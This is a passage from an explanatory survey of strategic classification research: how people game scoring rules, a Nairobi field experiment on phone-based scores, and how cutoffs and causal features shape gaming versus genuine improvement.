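Other costs can't be measured on a single scale. One applicant may find it easy to change jobs and hard to close an account, while another finds the reverse. Accepting each record then lets in a different mix of people, and whether to accept it depends on which others the rule accepts. Hardt and colleagues proved that getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard in general, even if the decision maker already knows who is qualified and costs behave like ordinary distances. No algorithm can do it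 efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that many problems that seem intractable are easy. In an intermediate case, the agent has a few routes, each with a separable cost, and takes the least costly one. The algorithm for separable costs still works there, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of routes.

NP-hardness concerns worst cases and near-perfect solutions, so methods can still do well on ordinary data. Levanon and Rosenfeld developed one in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021). Their method builds a smoothed version of people's responses into the classifier's training. In tests on spam data with simulated responses, an ordinary classifier was 81% accurate when nobody responded and about 54% accurate when people did. The new method was about 80% accurate when people responded, provided it anticipated the responses correctly. According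 to Podimata, other researchers object that no smooth version of the problem is available in many of the settings that motivate the field.

### How much data does it take?

Even with unlimited computing power, a decision maker has only a limited number of past cases to learn from. Learning theorists measure the richness of a family of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. If this dimension is finite, a finite number of cases is enough to learn a good rule. When people respond to the rules, the relevant VC dimension is that of the acceptance patterns after they have responded, which can be higher or lower than that of the original family. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that it is never more than 2 when costs are separable.

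Some researchers replace the cost function with a manipulation graph. Every possible record is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that a person with the first record can change it into the second. A loan applicant's record might have arrows to the same record with one more credit card or a higher-paid job. People whom the rule would reject switch to a record it accepts if an arrow leads to one, and otherwise keep the record they have.

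Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, proved that any family of rules that can be learned without gaming can also be learned with it, as long as there are a limited number of ways to change each record. The number of past cases needed grows roughly with the logarithm of that limit, so going from 10 possible changes to 1,000 about triples it. But if people arrive one at a time and the decision maker sees only their changed features, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of possible changes, so the same increase can mean about a hundred times as many mistakes.

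The limit on arrows is essential. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, built a family of rules with a VC dimension of 1 that becomes impossible to learn once every agent can move a fixed distance along a line. In a simplified version, each rule corresponds to a set of whole numbers. If the set contains 3, the rule accepts one point slightly above 3, and the exact distance above it is a code that identifies the set. Without gaming, a single accepted case therefore identifies the whole rule. But if people can move by a third, someone at 3⅓ can move to the accepted point and be accepted whenever 3 is in the set, whatever the code is. Their acceptance no longer reveals the code, and every combination of acceptances is possible at points such as 3⅓, 4⅓ and 5⅓.

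A real admissions rule wouldn't look like that. Filmus and colleagues show that learning is possible again if both the rules and the possible moves can be described using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers linear scores, many decision trees, common neural networks and the usual measures of distance. Their most general theorem guarantees that a finite sample is enough but doesn't specify its size. For narrower families, they give explicit limits on the sample size needed.

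A decision maker can also collect cleaner data by accepting everyone for a while, since nobody then has a reason to change their features. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, use this in an algorithm that flips a biased coin each round to decide whether to accept everyone and learn or to apply one of the rules still under consideration. Over short runs, this does better than the known methods that don't randomise. They prove that over long runs, the number of mistakes grows with the number of possible moves, however much a method randomises.

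A lender that accepts everyone for a round knowingly makes bad loans. In these models, the decision maker also learns the true outcome of every agent, including those it rejected. Real lenders and colleges rarely have that information, so they would learn more slowly than the theorems suggest.

A rule should also limit manipulation as well as mistakes. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, show that an earlier algorithm can stop making mistakes while agents keep manipulating their features forever. Their algorithms limit both by looking for the rule that leaves the widest margin between qualified and unqualified people. This requires a gap between the two groups. If the lender in the first example had no applicants between 0.45 and 0.7, unqualified applicants could not reach a cutoff of 0.7, and qualified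 applicants would meet it without manipulating their features. No such cutoff exists when scores are spread evenly.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Most of these results assume that the decision maker knows what manipulation costs. In the lender's case, a wrong guess does limited harm. If the true cost is 4 per unit instead of 5, people can move by 0.25, and the cutoff of 0.8 lets in 5 unqualified applicants in every 100. With many features, the harm can be far greater. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that for a broad class of cost functions, even a small error in the estimated cost can, in the worst case, leave a rule no more accurate than guessing. The paper considers policies that a government can introduce only once, so it cannot learn from failed rounds.

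Their remedy is to list the costs that seem plausible and choose the rule whose worst result across the list is least bad. If the lender knows only that the price is between 4 and 10, the most people can raise their scores is between 0.1 and 0.25. A cutoff of 0.775 then limits the mistakes to 7.5 in every 100 applicants. If the price is 4, the mistakes are all unqualified people who get in, and if it is 10, they are all qualified people who are turned down.

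Results on real data are less alarming than the worst case. In 2015, Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that was only roughly right. The method did better than a standard classifier even when the model had significant errors and there was only a little gaming. But the researchers simulated the gaming, so they tested the method only against errors they had thought of.

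The standard model also has everyone respond, and respond exactly. Even New York's teachers left some papers at 64, one point short of the pass mark, where exact best responses would have left none. Incomplete responses can change which rule is best. Let a share *p* of the lender's applicants respond while the rest leave their scores alone, whether because they don't know the rule or for some other reason. For a cutoff *t* between 0.6 and 0.8, the share of applicants whom the lender misjudges is

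*p*(0.8 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)(*t* − 0.6).

If more than half of the applicants respond, the best cutoff is still 0.8. If fewer than half do, the best cutoff is 0.6, which a lender unaware of gaming would also choose. For example, when 40% respond, a lender using a cutoff of 0.6 accepts 8 unqualified people in every 100 applicants, while one using 0.8 rejects 12 qualified people who didn't game the rule.

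Jagadeesan and colleagues, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), assume that people aim for an acceptable record but miss by a random amount. Under this assumption, the best cutoffs are less severe than in the standard model, and stable rules exist under a wider range of conditions. A decision maker can study individuals to estimate the size of the error and how much money or effort it takes to manipulate a record, before putting any rule into force.

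The last assumption is that one agent's response does not affect another's. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, return to the parents who buy books to impress an admissions office. If every family does this, books are no longer cheap. Similarly, a few applicants who falsely claim to be top of their class may go unnoticed, but if many do so, the university may audit everyone.

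This matters for a lender that measures costs in a small trial. Suppose raising a score costs 4 when nobody else is doing it, and the cost rises by 0.05 for each 1% of applicants who do. The trial involves few people, so the lender measures a cost of 4, expects applicants to raise their scores by 0.25, and announces a cutoff of 0.85. Once the rule applies to everyone, 20% of applicants raise their scores and the cost rises to 5. Applicants can then raise their scores by only 0.2, so the lender turns away 5 qualified people in every 100. The error could also go the other way, since the cost may fall as gaming spreads and people share what they have learned.

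Hossain and colleagues add a term to each agent's calculation for the harm that other agents' changes cause. After the decision maker announces the rule, the agents play a game among themselves. The decision maker has to predict the game's Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no agent can do better by changing only their own response. The paper proves that if manipulation costs are quadratic, any two agents harm each other equally, and the total harm is a smooth, convex function of everyone's changes, then the game has only one equilibrium and a computer can find it efficiently. Under these conditions the decision maker can also learn a good rule from past cases.

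The decision maker still has to know how much harm agents do to one another, which is probably harder to measure than what each of them spends. The model also bases each decision only on that agent's own features, so it leaves out competition for a fixed number of places, such as those in the top tenth of a Texas high school class.

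## Does a rule built to expect gaming work better on real people?

Simulated responses give a strategy-robust rule an advantage it may not have in practice. A better test is to offer real people money for beating the rule, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. As far as they know, they were the first to do so. The robust rules made smaller errors than the standard ones when participants knew the rule, and performed about the same when they didn't.

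### An app that paid people for using their phones differently

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that score them on how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that paid rewards instead. It ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features, such as when people called and texted, which apps they used and how full the battery was. The researchers recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones and registered the design in advance with the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economics trials. Each Wednesday the app offered every participant a new "challenge", and the money arrived a week later.

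The first 19 weeks were for measuring manipulation costs. In some weeks a participant received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phone. In others the app paid them for one randomly chosen behavior at a randomly chosen rate. In one message, the app promised 12 Kenyan shillings, then worth about 12 US cents, for every incoming call. In a few cases, the app deducted money for a behavior instead.

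From November 2019 the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, to people whose phone use made them look like a certain type of person, such as a high earner or someone who scores well on an intelligence test. The researchers randomly varied which type earned the payment, whether a standard or a robust rule set the amount, and whether the participant could see the rule. Participants who could not see the rule were told only the type. The others also got the formula in plain words, along with sliders that calculated their earnings. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

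Focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the researchers rounded the numbers and limited each rule to three features at most. Few real lenders would explain a score this clearly, so the experiment compares nearly perfect disclosure with almost none.

### What it takes to change a habit

The researchers assigned the rewards at random, so they could attribute the average difference between rewarded and unrewarded weeks to the rewards. In their model, the amount people change a behavior equals the reward divided by that behavior's manipulation cost. If one cent per text leads people to send 29 more texts a week, the manipulation cost of texting is 1/29, or about 0.035. The costs below come from Björkegren and colleagues, and the last column is one cent divided by each cost.

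| Behavior | Estimated manipulation cost | Extra per week for a reward of one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Receiving a text is nearly as easy to arrange as sending one, presumably because people can ask their friends to write. Something like this happened when the app paid for missed incoming calls. Participants then sent about four more texts for each cent of reward (standard error 1.3), and the researchers suspect that they were asking people to ring them. (The standard error shows how much an estimate could vary by chance. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily reflect no effect at all.)

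At the other extreme, the estimated cost of changing the average length of a call was more than three million. That figure reflects how little people responded, not a literal price, because the estimation method treats behaviors with weak responses as nearly impossible to change. Even the figure for texts is rough. A simpler analysis put the response at 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.1. When the researchers tested the rewarded behaviors together, though, the response was clear.

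People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People who called their technology skills advanced found it only 9% easier, so self-described skill explained little of the variation. In theory, these differences are why a robust rule should put less weight on easily changed features, and the experiment supports this. When the researchers removed the unexplained differences from their model, its predictions of which published rules would do well were no better than those of a model in which nobody responds to the rules.

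The costs changed the rules as the theory predicts. High earners in the sample made more calls, received more texts and sent fewer. The standard rule for income therefore paid 0.63 cents per call made and 0.07 cents per text received, and deducted 0.40 cents per text sent. The robust rule still paid 0.54 cents per call, but it deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent and ignored texts received. It also deducted 0.12 cents per evening text, because evening texts are harder to change.

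### Comparing the two kinds of rule

For each participant, the researchers knew what a perfectly informed rule would have paid. They measured a rule's error as the typical gap between that amount and the actual payment (the root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily). This table averages this error over eight targets, including income, intelligence, marital status and number of friends. Standard errors are in brackets.

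| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from weeks without rewards | $3.66 (0.02) | $3.74 (0.02) |
| Predicted by the model if participants see the rule | $7.78 (0.21) | $4.02 (0.02) |
| Measured, rule secret | $3.78 (0.08) | $3.71 (0.07) |
| Measured, rule disclosed | $4.64 (0.17) | $4.13 (0.13) |

The robust rules were slightly less accurate than the standard rules on ordinary phone use. When the rules were disclosed, the robust rules' error was 51 cents, or 11%, lower, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.021). For the income rule alone, the gap was 19 cents and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.495), since fewer than 100 participants saw each version.

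Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). If a decision maker disclosed the rule and also switched to a robust one, error would be only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points) higher than under the secret standard rule. By this measure, robust rules remove 59% (standard error 18.7 points) of the increase in error from disclosure. The disclosed robust rule's error was 11% higher than that of a secret robust rule.

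These percentages have changed between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, from April 2020, gave 23% for standard rules and about 8% for robust ones. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), from July 2023, gave 17% and 6% for the same experiment. The October 2025 version gives 23% and 9.3%, and an online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, dated August 2026, reports the same underlying errors with slightly different standard errors. The experiment had ended by January 2020, so the changes must come from the analysis. Robust rules had the lower percentage in every version, but the exact loss from disclosure is less certain than any single version suggests.

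Some participants had earlier earned rewards for the same behaviors that the final rules used, and the researchers had estimated the manipulation costs partly from their responses. When an appendix check excludes these participants, the disclosed robust rules still have a smaller error than the disclosed standard rules, at $4.11 (0.11) against $4.68 (0.16). But the secret standard rules have an error of $5.12, larger than when the same rules are disclosed, though with a standard error of 0.45 this may be noise. The experiment therefore supports the advantage of robust rules under disclosure more firmly than it supports any particular loss of accuracy from disclosing them.

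The model also greatly overestimated the error of the standard rules with disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that their method works by avoiding the rules most open to gaming, and doesn't need an exact forecast of how much people will game them. If they are right, even fairly rough cost estimates could help a decision maker.

The researchers also used the costs they had measured to simulate two common alternatives. The first let the standard method choose only among features that are hard to change. This made the rules harder to game, but it discarded useful information and sometimes left no feature predictive enough to use. The second retrained the rule repeatedly. After about four rounds, the retrained rule did nearly as well as the robust rule, but then it got worse. The rule for predicting intelligence ended up less accurate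 than it had been before any retraining.

### Participants often guessed wrong

Participants who saw only the target had to guess which behavior the app rewarded, and they guessed badly. Across all the rules, 39% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when participants could see the formula. Most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be convincing, even for participants who saw the formula.

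The income rule, which deducted money for texts, suggests how this can happen. People who tried to look like high earners without seeing the formula sent about 12 more texts a week on average (standard error 13), perhaps because they assumed richer people use their phones more. Those who saw it sent about 17 fewer (standard error 11) and made about 14 more calls (standard error 13).

With the formula, people responded roughly in proportion to the size of the reward, as quadratic costs imply, but they seemed to respond less when a behavior would lose them money than when it would earn them some. The researchers had few observations of such penalties. If the pattern is real, a rule that deducts points for a bad sign would attract less gaming than one that awards the same number of points for a good sign.

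### Small stakes, short weeks and willing participants

The average weekly payment was close to $4.80, the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. But most of the payment didn't depend on gaming. The standard income rule started from a fixed amount of about $3, and at its weights, the average changes among people who saw the formula were worth about 15 cents a week. A person who needs a loan to pay a hospital bill has far more reason to game a rule. But a loan has to be repaid, unlike the rewards, and the app openly invited people to look like someone they might not be, which no lender does. So it's hard to say whether real borrowers would game more or less than the participants did.

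Each challenge lasted a week, so participants who saw the formula had little time to find ways around it, and those facing a secret rule had little time to work it out. The researchers also never gave anyone a secret rule for a target after showing them the formula for it. Real gaming can be slower and more concentrated. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. The average response of a thousand ordinary users in a week is weak evidence of the risk from someone like him.

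The participants had smartphones, could travel to a research center in Nairobi and agreed to let an app track them. Many had taken part in earlier experiments. The analysis includes only the weeks when they accepted the challenge and uploaded their data. People this cooperative may be more willing than most to study a formula, though they may have less to gain from cheating than someone who seeks out a lender to defraud it.

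The choice of targets probably made the robust rules look better than they would on average. As a stress test, the researchers favored targets for which the two methods produced clearly different rules. They acknowledge that this tends to select targets that are more sensitive to manipulation. They also set by hand how much unexplained variation in gaming ability to build into the robust rules, and at first chose a value large enough to make those rules differ from the standard ones. After the experiment they found mistakes in their cost estimates, but these seem to have mattered little. They calculate that the typical robust rule they used would still deliver 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version.

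Neither kind of rule predicted income or intelligence well. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in either. A perfect rule for intelligence would have paid $10 to anyone above the median and nothing to anyone else, so paying everybody $5 would always miss by $5. The standard rule would have had an error of $4.97 even if nobody gamed it. The researchers attribute the weak predictions to a small, fairly uniform sample that they observed only briefly. A lender with years of repayment records might have better predictors, and would then lose more if gaming made them useless.

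### Can surveys or language models replace the experiment?

Few decision makers can spend months paying people to change their habits before introducing a rule. A cheaper option is to ask others what people would do. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 13 people with relevant expertise and 158 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. For example, they told respondents that a typical person sends 55 texts a week and asked how many that person would send if paid two cents for each. The manipulation costs implied by the answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

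Even such weak guesses could be useful. In a simulation based on the measured costs, a disclosed standard rule for income had an error of $3.88. A robust rule built on the survey's guesses reduced this to $3.64, and one built on the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. For intelligence, the guesses didn't help. Some respondents also thought of tricks that a model might leave out. One pointed out that if the app paid for each second of calling, two friends could leave the line open all day.

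Language models can answer many more questions than a survey panel can. Xie and colleagues had them advise simulated applicants, and the advice raised scores about as much as the best-response model predicted. In two of the five settings, GPT-5's advice raised scores by more than predicted. That doesn't make it a better response, because the score leaves out the applicant's effort. The applicants in the best-response model also used a straight-line approximation of the rule, so their choices weren't always the best available.

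The advice matched the theory on average, but it varied more from one applicant to another than the theoretical responses did. It was closest to the theory in settings with few features, where there are fewer ways to go wrong. In the law school setting, for example, applicants could change only their college grades and admissions test score. The researchers treated both as causal features, so gaming was impossible, and any sensible advice to study harder would raise the score. The loan setting was a better test of gaming because three of its five changeable features were proxies, such as the number of open credit lines.

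Simulated applicants can show a decision maker what advice people with thousands of different profiles are likely to get before the rule affects anyone, but not whether people would follow it. Xie and colleagues had every applicant do what the language model suggested. They also assumed how hard each feature was to change, which the Nairobi researchers spent 19 weeks measuring. In Nairobi, arranging one more incoming call was about 30 times as hard as sending one more text. Xie and colleagues leave a comparison with real human responses to future work.

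The two studies also had different results when the rule was secret. The language models raised scores without seeing the rule, while the Nairobi participants more often moved in the wrong direction. The tasks were different, though. Most people know that lenders dislike debt, but few would guess that high earners in Nairobi send fewer texts. Neither study gave real applicants a language model to consult, so it is unknown whether one would have helped with such an unintuitive rule.

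## When does a response improve the person and not only the record?

Sending fewer texts didn't make anyone in the Nairobi study richer, so the researchers could treat every response to the income rule as gaming. But a student who works harder to meet an admissions cutoff may learn more. A response changes the outcome only if the changed behavior helps cause that outcome, and decision makers often can't tell from their records whether it does.

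*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a company that screens software engineers partly by their open-source contributions, the code they write for public projects. Suppose that contributors tend to be better engineers. If this is because contributing teaches people to program, then contributions are a causal feature, and applicants who contribute more to impress the company become more skilled. If it is because people who already program well like to contribute, then contributions are a proxy feature, and applicants who contribute more change only their record. The company could see the same correlation in either case.

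A feature can also be a proxy because of confounding. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives a lending example in which a higher income may itself help a borrower repay, while education may predict repayment only because social background affects both.

### Study or copying

Exam scores and homework marks don't cause knowledge either, but a grade based on them can still get students to study. Suppose an hour of study adds one point to a student's exam and one to their homework, while an hour of copying answers adds two points to the homework only. If the teacher gives the exam a weight of *e* and homework a weight of *h*, an hour of study adds *e* + *h* to the grade and an hour of copying adds 2*h*, so students study only if *e* is greater than *h*. If the exam counts for 60% of the grade, an hour of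 study adds 1 point and an hour of copying adds 0.8. If the exam counts for 40%, study still adds 1 point but copying adds 1.2, so students copy.

In this example the teacher could ignore homework. That stops working if students can also cheat on the exam, gaining 1.5 points an hour. Students then gain more from cheating than from studying if only the exam counts, and more from copying if only homework counts. But if the exam counts for 60% of the grade and homework for 40%, an hour of study adds 1 point to the grade, an hour of cheating 0.9 and an hour of copying 0.8. Study is the slowest way to raise either mark, but it is the only activity that raises both. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest the same approach for a restaurant review site. A restaurant can pay people to write good reviews or to check in at the door, but better food brings in both reviews and visitors, so the site may do well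 to count both.

If cheating on the exam instead adds three points an hour, a student can replace an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 30 minutes of copying, get the same two marks, and use the remaining ten minutes to raise them further. This swap gives the student a higher overall grade under any formula that rewards better marks, so study can't be made worthwhile by changing the weights or by using a more complicated formula, such as one with a bonus for doing well on both.

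Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in their model, a rule can induce a given mix of activities exactly when the agent cannot replace part of it with other activities that take less effort and leave every feature at least as high. In that case, a linear rule is enough, and a computer can find its weights quickly. For example, suppose no other activities can match the exam and homework points from an hour of study in less than an hour. A standard result in linear programming then guarantees that exam and homework points can be weighted so that no other activity raises the total score more per hour.

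The theorem assumes that agents have a fixed budget of effort and divide it to get the best score. Each feature must rise with effort, with returns that stay constant or diminish, so that a student who can't gain by shifting a little time can't gain by shifting a lot. The teacher has to know how many points each activity yields. The student must also always be able to get a better result by raising some mark. A pass-fail test doesn't meet this condition, because a student who is sure to pass can stop. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies pass-fail rules, with a wider range of costs and with agents who may not fully understand the rule or what affects what.

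Even in the original model, finding which mixes a rule can induce is easier than choosing the best one. Choosing the best mix can be NP-hard if the teacher would accept many different activities.

### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

The teacher in this example already knows that studying teaches and copying doesn't. Miller and colleagues argue that anyone who designs a rule to reward improvement needs knowledge of this kind. They define the improvement that a rule brings about as

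average outcome after people respond − average outcome before.

They say the rule encourages improvement if the result is positive, and gaming otherwise. This is cruder than ordinary usage, since a rule that nobody responds to also counts as encouraging gaming. The company can't simply take the "after" figure from old records, because it needs to know how skilled this applicant would be if she contributed more, and its records show only how skilled other people are who contributed more for their own reasons.

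A decision maker can encourage improvement without using causal features. In an example by Miller and colleagues, a causal feature affects the outcome, the outcome affects a proxy, and the rule uses only the proxy. These could be training, skill and a test score. If training makes it easier to prepare for the test, applicants do both. Under some assumptions about effort, everyone raises their test score by 1 and their training by 0.5, which raises their skill by 0.5. But if training and test preparation make each other harder, the same rule leads applicants to train less, and their skill falls. So the decision maker has to know whether each activity makes the other easier or harder, as well as what causes what.

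Miller and colleagues prove that rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge by imagining a method that can take any set of data and costs and either produce a rule that encourages improvement or correctly report that none exists. Suppose the method is given the company's data, with costs set so that applicants can change only their open-source contributions. It will find a rule if contributing builds skill, and report that none exists if skill leads to contributions instead, so its output shows which is the cause. Repeating this for every pair of linked variables gives the direction of every causal link. Observational data alone generally can't reveal those directions, so the method would have solved a problem that usually takes experiments or outside knowledge.

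The proof assumes that the designer knows which variables are directly linked, that there are no hidden common causes, and that for every causal link some change in the cause would raise the effect on average. It requires people to act only approximately in their own best interest. Miller and colleagues stress that these are not "hardness results per se", because nothing prevents a decision maker from working out what causes what. The proof also concerns a method that succeeds on every problem, including artificial ones, so an individual employer might still reward the right thing by luck. Common sense is not a reliable substitute for causal analysis. Miller and colleagues cite evidence from 2016 that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, even though the idea sounds plausible.

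Their result doesn't conflict with Kleinberg and Raghavan's, which assumes the evaluator knows what each kind of effort produces. Other models assume the same knowledge less explicitly. Many assume a formula that turns a person's features into their true quality, which amounts to assuming that every feature in the formula is causal. Others assume that changes which make people better qualified are harder to make than changes which don't. Miller and colleagues prove that working out these differences in difficulty from data would also reveal the direction of every causal link.

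### What a decision maker can do with causal features

Suppose a lender does know that income is causal. Borrowers with family support repay if they earn at least $2,000 a month, and those without it need $3,000. The lender can't see who has support, so it announces a cutoff of $3,000 on income alone. Supported applicants who earn $2,500 fall below the cutoff, though they would have repaid. But if everyone who earns $2,000 or more can raise their income to $3,000, they all do so, and the lender makes no mistakes. Góis and colleagues prove that this holds more generally when the hidden factor matters only within a limited range and people can move beyond that range. The rule still works if people later become willing to make larger changes.

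When people can't move that far, the lender wrongly turns away some supported applicants and loses any information that education provides about who has support. A rule that uses education would keep this information but would lead some applicants to work toward qualifications that don't help them repay. The case for using only causal features is therefore strongest when people respond a lot.

The same choice arises when lenders advise the people they reject, a practice called algorithmic recourse. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues warn in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) that advice aimed only at raising a score may steer people toward gaming, for example by opening credit card accounts they don't need. The score then predicts less well, the lender retrains it, and the advice stops working. In their experiments on credit data, rules that accounted for causal links gave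 applicants less reason to change proxy features. Their method requires knowing those links and the strength of each one, and it assumes that applicants follow the advice.

### When do stricter cutoffs help?

If people can either game a score or improve, the cutoff affects which they choose. Suppose a college place is worth 1 to every applicant. Gaming adds 10 points to a score and costs 0.2, while improvement adds 20 points and costs 0.5. Applicants choose the less costly route that gets them in, and do nothing if neither does.

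| Original score | Response to a cutoff of 70 | Response to a cutoff of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | Improve | Give up |
| 60–69 | Game | Improve |
| 70–79 | Get in without changing anything | Game |

The stricter cutoff leads people who would have gamed to improve instead, because gaming no longer gets them past it. It also makes the next group down give up and gives people who were already good enough a reason to game. Whether improvement rises overall depends on the size of each group. If a place isn't worth the effort of improving, nobody improves at either cutoff.

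Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, analyze a richer model of this kind, in which the number of points each action adds is uncertain. They prove that under certain conditions a firm that anticipates both gaming and improvement sets a higher cutoff than a firm that ignores them. The higher cutoff reduces gaming among unqualified people and increases it among qualified people. If improving is not too hard, it also leads more people in both groups to improve. One condition is that the scores of unqualified people span a narrower range than the one in which improving is worthwhile. The firm can then move nearly all of them into the table's "improve" row and leave few in the row for people who give up. In a population with a long tail of low scores, a stricter cutoff could discourage more people than it motivates.

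A stricter cutoff can also encourage gaming when gaming can achieve the same result as improvement. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) considers students who can hire a qualified impostor to sit an exam. Improvement succeeds with probability *q*, and the college catches an impostor with probability *ε*. When the cutoff is very low, a student who hires an impostor risks losing a place they would probably have won anyway. As the cutoff rises, they have less to lose. If *q* + *ε* is at least 1, the share of unqualified students who game keeps rising with the cutoff. If the sum is below 1, the share rises to a peak and then falls. But the model assumes that every unqualified student either games or improves, so it can't show how many would give up because of a strict cutoff.

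Improvement may also be partial. The lender in the earlier example chose a cutoff of 0.6 if it ignored responses and 0.8 if it treated them all as gaming. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume instead that people who change their features become as likely to succeed as those who already had the new features. If 40% of people with a certain score repay and 60% of those with a higher score do, someone who moves from the lower score to the higher one now has a 60% chance of repaying. For a single score, they prove that the best cutoff lies between the one that ignores responses and the one that treats them all as gaming, or equals one of them.

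They also simulated responses to three kinds of rule on real credit data from the scoring company FICO:

| Rule | People who changed their features | Of these, how many improved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 141 | 35 | 38.9% |
| Treats all responses as gaming | 44 | 17 | 32.5% |
| Allows for improvement | 92 | 47 | 22.0% |

The simulation assumes that changing the features changes repayment. If the features were only proxies, the 47 people would be no better at repaying than before. Shrivastava and colleagues advise a decision maker who can't learn how outcomes will change to treat all responses as gaming, because under their assumptions the ideal rule that does so performs at least as well as the ideal rule that ignores responses. This doesn't always hold for rules trained on real data. They had to reweight the cases in their law school data because one outcome was rare,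 and on that data the rule that treated all responses as gaming had an error of 30%, compared with 5% for the rule that ignored them.

### Rules with several levels

If gaming is always an easier way to gain a point than improving, and the two are otherwise the same, nobody improves for a single decision. Repeated decisions can change this, because skill, unlike a faked result, lasts. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) study people who take a test in every period and then move up a level, move down or stay, with larger rewards at higher levels.

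Let a point of skill cost *c*⁺, let a share *γ* of it survive until the next period, and let people value the next period at a fraction *β* of the present one. A point gained today saves *γc*⁺ of effort next time, which is worth *βγc*⁺ now. The effective cost of the point is therefore

(1 − *βγ*)*c*⁺.

Huang and colleagues prove that no set of cutoffs can get anyone to improve if gaming costs less per point than a threshold that depends on *β* and *γ*. When both are 0.8, gaming must cost at least 36% as much as improvement for any set of cutoffs to work.

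Even above that limit, the cutoff affects whether people improve or game the test. With one test that people take repeatedly, a moderate cutoff leads those within reach to improve and the rest to do nothing. At a somewhat higher cutoff, people close to it improve, those further away game the test, and those furthest away give up. For the middle group, becoming good enough and staying there is not worth the effort, but a faked pass still earns one period's reward. At a very high cutoff, people only game the test or give up. A very low cutoff also encourages gaming if being at a higher level itself builds skill, as when a good exam result brings a student more attention from the teacher. People can then fake their way up and gain some of the skill once they are there.

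This is the reverse of the pattern in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, where the people closest to the cutoff game. In their model, each action takes a fixed amount of effort, so someone who needs only a few points chooses gaming because it takes less. In the repeated model, effort increases with the number of points gained, and people have to keep qualifying. A decision maker would need to know which model fits its applicants before deciding whom to watch for gaming.

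Several levels can raise people's skill further than one can. Huang and colleagues space the cutoffs so that the skill people gain from being at a level exactly replaces what they forget. Someone who reaches a level honestly can then stay there without further effort, and the next level is close enough to be worth reaching. If the reward for promotion is large enough and gaming takes enough effort, people will climb to any level, however high, without gaming. At the values above, gaming must take at least about 48% as much effort as improvement. If being at a level doesn't build skill, no design can raise people's skill past a certain point, because people with more skill also lose more of it.

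These designs are fragile if the designer is too optimistic about how easily people can improve. In a simulation with starting scores based on FICO data, the best design had six levels and no gaming. When the designer overestimated by 10% how much skill people retain, everyone gamed and the design lost 82% of its value. Underestimating by 30% how much effort improvement takes also led nearly everyone to game. The opposite errors did almost no harm. A designer who isn't sure what people can manage should therefore set easier steps.

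*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tests that give no verdict when the evidence is unclear. If the steps between levels are small enough, a person who never games does better in the long run than one who never improves. This can fail if gaming takes much less effort than improving or the rewards are very large. In the paper's main simulation, gaming took only slightly less effort, at 0.75 per point compared with 0.80 for improving. The proof compares two people who each plan one step at a time, so it doesn't show that a person who plans ahead would avoid gaming. In simulations, people who mostly gamed but occasionally improved could leave the decision maker worse off than people who only gamed, because they reached more levels and gamed those too.

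### Who decides what counts as gaming?

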